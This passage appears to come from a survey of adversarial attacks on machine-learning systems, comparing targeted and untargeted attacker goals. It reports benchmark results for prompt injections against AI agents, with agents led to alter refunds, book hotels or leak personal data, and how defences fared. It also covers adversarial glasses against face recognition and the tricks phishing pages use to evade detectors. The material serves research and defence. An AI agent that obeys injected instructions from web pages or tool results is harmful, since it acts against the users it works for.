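Part of this follows from the number of options alone. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so an attacker who can force at least one wrong answer can force a chosen one and every one, as with the two-label spam filter. With six options, full control means being able to force each of the five wrong answers on the same record. If each wrong answer independently had a one-in-three chance of being within reach, the attacker would have full control of 33% of two-option records but only 0.4% of six-option records.

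But the number of options can't be the whole explanation, because full control of both JEV models was more common with two wrong answers than with one. The tasks also differ. Attacks on JEV succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time on three tasks where the text largely settles the answer, such as identifying the subject of a complaint. All three have at least six options, and together they account for 45 of the 105 records in the bottom category. On a five-option task of identifying which file a software fix changed, attacks succeeded at least 83% of the time on every model.

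A tester could separate the two effects by running the same records with shorter and longer menus. Until someone does, operators shouldn't rely on the 1% or 2% figure for a nine-option menu or on the 20% average for a two-option menu.

### Changing what an agent says and what it does

Agents that browse the web don't choose from a fixed list of actions, but testers can still separate attackers' goals by their effects. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with one page that contained an injection and one that didn't. The team included researchers from Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. They found 32,187 of the injections on live websites and took the rest from an earlier benchmark. They labelled about 43% of all the injections as seeking an unauthorised action, 34% as trying to disrupt the user's task and 18% as trying to extract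 data.

Chen and colleagues then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Each test began with the original injection. If it failed, other language models rewrote it based on the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The success rates in the table, except those in the last column, are therefore for a persistent attacker who needs to succeed only once per task.

| Agent | Answer-only goals | Goals that change application state | All goals | Original injection only, all goals |
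|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% | 2.05% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% | 0.49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% | 0.59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% | 2.93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% | 4.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% | 2.93% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% | 0.59% |

Answer-only goals concern what the agent tells the user, such as a false claim or an unwanted recommendation. State-changing goals require the attacker to alter something in the workspace, such as a file, an email or a setting. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 40.57% of the answer-only goals and 7.90% of the state-changing ones.

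The pooled rate of 30.66% depends on how many goals of each kind Chen and colleagues tested. Their percentages are consistent with about 700 answer-only goals and 290 state-changing ones, so the pooled rate mostly reflects what agents said. If nine in ten goals had required changing application state, the same two success rates would have given Sonnet 5 a pooled rate of about 11%. Kimi K2's would have been 92%, almost unchanged.

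The pooled rate also understates how much the agents differ on state-changing goals. Attackers achieved answer-only goals about 2.4 times as often on Kimi K2 as on Sonnet 5, but state-changing goals more than 11 times as often. The state-changing column is more relevant to a company whose agent can send email or change files. The answer-only column is more relevant for an agent that only answers questions, though a wrong answer can still do a lot of damage if someone acts on it.

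Chen and colleagues used a detector to screen pages before Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read them. It helped more against attacks with state-changing goals than against those with answer-only goals. The detector reduced attack success after 64 attempts from 82.13% to 66.67% for state-changing goals and from 98.00% to 91.29% for answer-only goals. It also blocked some harmless pages, and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 97.85% to 91.21%, a drawback for an owner worried about availability.

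The user may not notice an attack on the agent's actions. In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on the agent with the detector, the agent also completed the user's task. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the user's task would have missed those 182 attacks.

### Full and partial success

Testers also have to decide how much of a goal the attacker must achieve. The AgentDojo goal that no attack achieved required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one but not the other. If an agent booked the hotel in half of its runs and leaked the information in the other half, the full success rate would be 0% and the partial success rate 100%.

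The 0% is accurate for an attacker who needed both actions, but it leaves out any harm to a user who had paid for the hotel. Deciding whether to count half-completed goals is like choosing a similarity cut-off in attacks on image descriptions, except that each half of a goal can cause real harm by itself.

Chen and colleagues used both standards. In the tests with up to 64 attempts, an attack succeeded only if the agent met the conditions they had set for the goal. In a separate test, each model carried out a task on an attacked page, and another language model judged whether it had followed the injection at all. The judge could count an attempted tool call, a tone or format specified only in the injection, or a response that moved toward the injection's instructions without completing them.

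Claude Sonnet 5's results differ greatly between the two standards. The original injections achieved their full goals on 2.05% of its tasks. Under the looser standard, it followed the injection on at least 19.74% of pages, counting only pages where it also identified the attack in a separate detection test. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 0.49% and 1.97%. Across all the models compared, about 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had recognised as attacks when asked.

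These two tests could lead an owner to opposite conclusions about which model is more resistant. Sonnet 5 looked much worse than GPT-5.5 when any step towards following the injected instructions counted as a success for the attacker, but it was more resistant when a persistent attacker had to achieve the whole goal. The tests also used different pages, tools and instructions to the agent, so the definition of success may account for only part of the difference in results.

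Measures can also differ in whether they count an attempted action as a success for the attacker. AgentDojo checks whether the simulated world has changed, so a payment that fails because the account is empty might not count. A tester who counts the agent's request to make the payment would record a success. Counting requests is a reasonable way to measure the agent's judgement, but it overstates how often the attacker gets paid.

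### Goals close to the user's own task

Many of the attackers' goals in these benchmarks have little to do with what the user wanted. For example, a user asks for a summary of a document, and the attacker wants the model to advertise a product. A model might learn to reject such obvious changes of subject but still follow an attacker's instruction to change the summary slightly.

Gong and colleagues built NTBench, the benchmark described in "On Task, Off Track", to test this. They started with a correct answer to each task and had a language model propose similar answers that were wrong or harmful. In one example, a workshop announcement should give the starting time as 10 a.m. An "incorrect" goal is to change the time to 11 a.m., and a "harmful" goal is to add the organiser's private phone number.

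They compared these goals with more distant ones from existing benchmarks, which they call fixed targets. Each model faced three attacks of each kind per task, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one succeeded. The language tasks include answering questions, completing code and summarising.

| Model | Language: fixed | Language: incorrect | Language: harmful | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful |
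|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
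| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

Every model did worse against the nearby goals overall, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. The largest differences were on individual datasets. When the task was to write the next line of a program, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every fixed-target attack, but attacks with incorrect goals succeeded in 56.6% of cases.

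Gong and colleagues conclude that resistance to one set of goals need not extend to another. Their strongest evidence that rankings change is the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on language tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol did better against fixed targets (0.4% against 2.4%) but clearly worse against incorrect ones (33.0% against 19.2%). They give more prominence to Gemini 3.7 Flash having the lowest rate for incorrect goals and Claude Opus 5 the lowest for harmful ones, but Claude Opus 5's lead is 0.2 points, or about three tasks out of 1,399.

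The results don't show that these goals are easier because they are close to the user's task. The nearby goals were written for each task, while the fixed targets came from a general pool, so the two sets differ in relevance as well as distance. In the agent tests, Gong and colleagues also dropped nearby goals that another model couldn't carry out when told to, but they didn't describe a similar filter for the fixed targets. They checked nearby actions by looking for a matching tool call and fixed targets by looking at the state of the simulated world. They warn that the rates reflect these different criteria.

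Some of the nearby goals may not have been real violations. Human experts who checked a sample from the language tasks agreed that 91.3% of the incorrect goals were wrong and that 86.7% of the harmful ones were harmful. Such errors are too few to explain a rise from 0.4% to 33.0%, but they could affect comparisons between models that differ by a few percentage points.

The higher success rates may not help an attacker who wants one particular outcome, because the testers chose the goals. A wrong starting time is no use to someone who wants the agent to change a password, and Gong and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't show improved success for a fixed objective. The rates matter more to an owner who fears any plausible error. In that respect, the incorrect goals resemble an untargeted test on ImageNet, where the easiest mistake is often a similar breed of dog. With an agent, though,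 a small error can be expensive, since a payment to the wrong account may otherwise look exactly like the one the user requested.

### The same outcome for different reasons

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) also studies attacks that tamper with the user's own task. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, wrote 90 cases set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. In one case, the platform's records allow a refund of $899.99, but a buyer tries to get the agent to pay $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund anyway, so the attack changes only the amount.

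The harmful outcome stayed the same within each case, but the planted text varied in what it was meant to make the agent believe. Some attacks gave the agent a new objective. Others misled it about the rules, the consequences of an action, the available actions, the meaning of something it had read or the current facts. The table gives average success rates for five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

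| What the planted text tried to change | No defence | Defence that removes suspected injections | Defence that restricts tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The expected consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| The available actions | 19.0% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| The meaning of an observation | 12.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
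| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% | 18.1% |

Removing suspected injections cut the success of attacks on the objective by 84%, but of attacks on the current facts by only 35%. A tester who tried only new objectives would have greatly overestimated the defence. Not every case had an attack of every kind, so small differences between the rows may come from the cases rather than the arguments.

This comparison supports the idea that an agent can resist one argument for an outcome and accept a different one. It doesn't test whether resistance to one goal extends to another, because each case has a single harmful outcome. Any low targeted rate may therefore reflect the attacker's choice of argument rather than the agent's resistance to the goal.

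How well restricting tool use works depends on the attacker's goal. This defence lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent needed the same tools to do its job and to do the harm. In the AgentDojo tests, a different defence that let GPT-4o use only the tools it needed for the task reduced targeted success to 7.5%. It worked well because many users only wanted the agent to read something, while the attackers needed it to send or change something. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that this kind of protection would fail when the user's task and the attacker's goal needed the same tools, as they did in 17% of their cases. The task and the attack need the same tools in nearly every case of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

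Attacks in these tests succeeded least often against CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions based on untrusted sources. They succeeded 1.3% of the time, but agents protected by CaMeL completed only 13.3% of their tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 95.3% for agents with no defence.

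## What attackers of deployed systems try to achieve

Researchers who test agents choose the attacker's goals themselves, so their results can't show what attackers of deployed systems want. People often claim that real attackers mostly want something specific. Face recognition is a useful place to start checking this because the field has names for both targeted and indiscriminate goals. Impersonation is a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the system to identify them as one chosen person. In dodging, the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised, so any wrong name is enough.

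### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues pursued both goals in person. Three of them acted as the attackers, with full access to two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Both networks were trained on the attackers' faces, because a network trained without them would always give the attackers a wrong name.

For each attack, a program computed a coloured pattern for the front of a pair of glasses. It searched for one pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, and favoured smooth patterns in colours that an ordinary printer could reproduce. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents. The wearers then posed in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression and slight changes of pose. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. For impersonation, the researchers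 drew the targets at random from the people the network could recognise.

| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 10 | 80.00% | 16.13% (as Clive Owen) | 0% |
| Second author | 10 | 97.22% | 88.00% (as the first author) | 75.00% |
| Third author | 10 | 100% | 87.87% (as Milla Jovovich) | 48.48% |
| First author | 143 | 100% | 100% (as Carson Daly) | 100% |
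| Second author | 143 | 100% | 16.22% (as Colin Powell) | 0% |
| Third author | 143 | 100% | 100% (as John Malkovich) | 100% |

The last column is for a stricter system, which accepts a name only if the network gives it a probability above 0.85 (for ten people) or 0.90 (for 143).

Dodging succeeded 96% of the time on average, and impersonation 68%, or 54% with the threshold. These averages are rough because they come from three people and six targets. Impersonation worked about one time in six for two of the pairs and most of the time for the others. Sharif and colleagues note that one in six may be enough to get past a system that allows unlimited attempts, but with the threshold, none of the photographs from those two pairs would have passed.

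Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder, but can only help someone who is trying to avoid being recognized. If the system already fails to match a photograph to the person in it, a stricter threshold won't fix that. This gives someone protecting a laptop a reason to raise the threshold and someone running a watchlist a reason to lower it.

The standard glasses never let the first author dodge recognition by the ten-person network, possibly because the first author was the only attacker who wore glasses in its training photographs. The 80% in the table comes from larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of 6%.

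Sharif and colleagues also added glasses to photographs digitally. Dodging succeeded every time. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two networks in the table, but only 91.67% of the time on a third network, which could recognize 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues suggest that other people's faces lay between some attackers and their targets, much as a third label can lie between two others in a linear classifier.

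The researchers had less access to Face++, a commercial service, and could only send it photographs and read its top three answers. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to avoid recognition in several images, so they concentrated on impersonation. This succeeded in all three runs for all four pairs of attacker and target, taking an average of 25 to 134 queries. They didn't test these glasses in person.

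Some dodgers may want the system to detect no face at all, which is a specific output, rather than give them a wrong name. A wrong name can get someone else into trouble, and it may attract attention at an airport that checks faces against a passenger list. Sharif and colleagues altered photographs to hide 19 of 20 faces from a widely used face detector, and hid all 20 after adding accessories such as a wig or a winter hat.

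*Invisible Mask* (2018) also found impersonation harder than dodging, with a cap that had three infrared lights on its peak. Dodging succeeded every time, while a search on a large collection of photographs found a way to impersonate someone in over 70% of cases. The 70% appears to measure how often a suitable pattern of light existed, not how often a wearer passed as the target.

### Impostors and concealers

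Testers of commercial biometric systems also separate the two goals. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers attacks in which someone tries to defeat the system's rules by presenting a fake, such as a mask, or their own features to the sensor. The standard uses the term "impostor" for an impersonator and "concealer" for a dodger, and has separate sections on the fakes that each would use. Its abbreviations, listed in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, include one for the rate at which a system accepts impostors and others for the rates at which it rejects concealers or fails to identify them.

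Even the impostor's goal can be more or less specific. The same database, whose English name is Information system Product regulation, gives the standard's definition of a successful attack on a system that searches a list of people. Testers count either the cases in which the system returns the identity the impostor wanted or the cases in which it returns any identity, depending on how the system will be used.

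Suppose a camera opens an office door when it recognizes any of 200 employees. A burglar needs the camera to match them with an employee, but any of the 200 will do. The attack still isn't untargeted, because the door would stay shut if the camera labeled them "unknown visitor". Busch (2024) distinguishes this kind of access from access that also requires a second factor, such as a card. If the card belongs to one employee, the burglar has to pass as that employee.

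Busch's example of a concealer is someone avoiding a watchlist, who may only have to turn their head away from the standard pose. An attacker can also want both to hide their own identity and to pass as someone else, as a banned gambler might do by entering a casino as another customer.

ISO/IEC also warn against relying on average detection rates, with an example of two systems tested on ten kinds of fake. One system catches nine kinds every time and always misses the tenth, so it detects 90% of the attacks overall. The other detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time. The standard adds that error rates for one set of fakes can't be assumed to hold for another. A laboratory can't collect every possible fake, so it can't estimate the risk from an attacker who invents a new one.

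The US standards institute NIST used the same division when it tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) gives getting into someone's bank account as an example of impersonation, and entering a casino unrecognised as an example of evasion, its word for dodging. These examples illustrate motives and are not counts of real attacks. NIST scored five kinds of attack for impersonation and nine for evasion, and listed the best algorithms for each goal separately.

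Accuracy varied widely between algorithms, goals and kinds of attack. Several developers' algorithms could detect printed photographs, images replayed on a screen, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks, but some other attacks produced high error rates with every algorithm. The test used stored images and publicly known attacks, so a new kind of mask could be harder to detect.

Vendors can choose which attacker goal their algorithms are tested against. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that a company called Alice took part only in the impersonation test. Its algorithm was one of three that rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the test with realistic silicone masks. A casino could learn little from this result, because casinos are worried about evasion. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate'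 leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that ID R&D's algorithm missed almost none of the printed photographs and screen replays. Both articles cover vendors' own claims about their results.

NIST's evaluation separates attackers by goal, but it measured only whether software could correctly label a face "attack" or "genuine", not whether the attacker would have passed as the chosen person. A mask that the software fails to flag might still look nothing like the account holder.

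### Attackers who want the verdict "harmless"

People who send spam, malware or phishing pages, or who post forbidden content, usually want the system that checks their material to classify it as harmless. This goal is specific, as the common claim says, because getting a harmless file blocked as malware is no use to them. But as with the two-label spam filter, any error on a malicious input achieves this goal. An untargeted test therefore describes these attackers as well as a targeted one, provided that testers count only malicious inputs.

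Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point out that security professionals define evasion by the attacker's goal, which is to get something malicious classified as benign by whatever method. Machine learning researchers would instead call it poisoning if the attacker got malware past a detector by altering the training data.

One of Apruzzese's co-authors, a researcher at Meta, describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers of defence. The layers look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and, last of all, forbidden content. Only the last resembles the classifiers that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to solve a puzzle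 or just wait.

Spammers also need many posts to get through, because most people who see a post don't buy anything, so each one earns very little. A spammer would therefore rarely be satisfied if one message in a hundred got through, and posting in bulk makes the spammer easier to catch. By contrast, ordinary users who post nudity or hate speech may care about only one post. They want the same classification as the spammer, but for a specific input.

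### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for attacks in a security company's records of its working phishing detector, which combines several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that appeared to imitate the 40 most commonly imitated websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other pages they checked were hard to classify for other reasons, such as a company's new logo.

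They then identified the tactics that the makers of the 100 pages had used. The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages used several tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
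| Added extra forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, for example as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that some of the pages' makers computed one, because a finished page rarely shows how someone made it. They think it unlikely, since the simple tricks take little effort and often work.

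The tactics also show how a specific goal can include an unspecific one. The phisher wants the whole system to label a page harmless, but one of its classifiers identifies the company a logo belongs to. If the page imitates a bank, the phisher would probably benefit if that classifier output any other company, or none. An untargeted attack on the classifier can therefore serve a specific goal for the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues use "targeted" in yet another sense, for a page that imitates a particular website. The phisher chooses that website to deceive the visitor and would prefer that the detector miss the imitation.

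The sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common among the uncertain pages, but much weaker evidence that nobody used sophisticated methods. It also covers only one company and one month.

In two contests, attackers used simple methods to evade detectors. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing their appearance, so that seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector. The winners used 320 queries and relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They took all 42 days of the contest, whereas the third-placed entrant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries. In a 2020 malware contest,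 the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

Cost probably explains much of this. Konstantin Berlin, who ran AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with nothing obvious in common, rather than computing an adversarial example. If such tools became cheap, records from 2022 would be a poor guide to attackers' methods, though attackers might still want the same verdict from the system.

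Apruzzese and colleagues then compared these cases with published research. From 1,549 papers presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, they selected 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them. They left out some related areas, including federated learning. Of these 88 papers, 52% studied evasion and 63% tested on images, but only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

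The review used 12 questions to examine each paper, covering matters such as cost, type of data and what the attacker knew. It is good evidence that research and practice concentrate on different systems, but it can't show which goal researchers measured more often, because none of the questions was whether the attack was targeted or untargeted.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned how robust accuracy, the field's standard measure, applies to deployed systems.

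### Incident records

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the paper, Apruzzese says they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

However, a keyword search is a weak test, because a journalist who reports that someone fooled a camera may not use either term. A search for "impersonation" would return irrelevant reports, because the word often refers to deceiving people. For example, one report in the AI Incident Database concerns a scammer who posed as Google support on the phone. The scammer wanted something specific, but tried to get it by deceiving the person who answered rather than a classifier.

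Some collections of "real-world" attacks include cases without a real attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed examples mainly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some of them, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a realistic attacker's goal. Although these cases show what an attacker could do to a deployed system, they aren't evidence of what attackers want.

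Later collections are still small. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier and new reports to collect 32 AI security incidents. They tried to analyse the attackers' goals, but published reports contain too little detail about the company and its system to investigate motives thoroughly. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider it established that attackers exploit AI systems in practice, in increasingly varied ways. They call for a reporting scheme designed for AI security incidents, because existing schemes for general security and AI safety don't capture these incidents well enough.

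As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. The paper doesn't include a new search of incidents. Its own argument is that outsiders can't normally read such a detector's parameters or send it queries.

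Any count of incidents will miss attacks that nobody noticed, and an attacker who wants a single mistake is harder to notice than one who wants the system to stop working. Companies also choose what to disclose. A company whose service fails in public may have to explain why, whereas a bank that let in one impostor can keep quiet. Both effects would make attacks with specific goals look rarer than they are. Researchers and reporters who compile incidents may make them look more common if they prefer striking stories about a chosen victim.

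Attacks on language models are easier to classify, because the attacker often states the goal in the text. Most of the injections that Chen and colleagues collected came from live websites. The majority were written to obtain data or cause an unauthorised action, and about a third to disrupt the user's task. This is some of the best evidence that attackers' goals are often specific, but it also suggests that disruption is common. The labels cover only the requests in the text, so we can't tell from them whether the author was a criminal, a prankster or a researcher, or whether any agent obeyed.

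### What practitioners know

People who run machine-learning systems might know about attacks that never became public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI, mostly for companies based in Europe or North America. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and 201 participants answered every question.

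Grosse and colleagues took attackers' goals from academic papers rather than asking survey participants about them. They treated poisoning as an attack on availability, and backdoors and evasion as attacks on integrity. They asked participants what outsiders could access, and worked out which attacks that access would allow. Outsiders had enough access for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could access their training data, but others used public data, which an attacker might alter before the company collected it.

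They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |

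The other 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few participants set a limit in that range. Participants usually allowed no queries, very few, or an unlimited number.

For this comparison, Grosse and colleagues "ignored whether attacks are targeted or untargeted" and used the lowest query count reported for each attack. An attacker who needs a chosen output often needs more queries than one who accepts any error, so the table may make targeted attacks look more practical than they are. This depends on the system, though, since Birur and colleagues' successful attacks on decision models typically needed fewer than 100 queries.

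Practitioners can report only the attacks and weaknesses they recognise. Grosse and colleagues warn that their figures cover the forms of access that participants knew about, and that the real threat may be greater. They also asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50, with about a quarter below 25 and a quarter above 75, and Grosse and colleagues judged them too uninformative to use.
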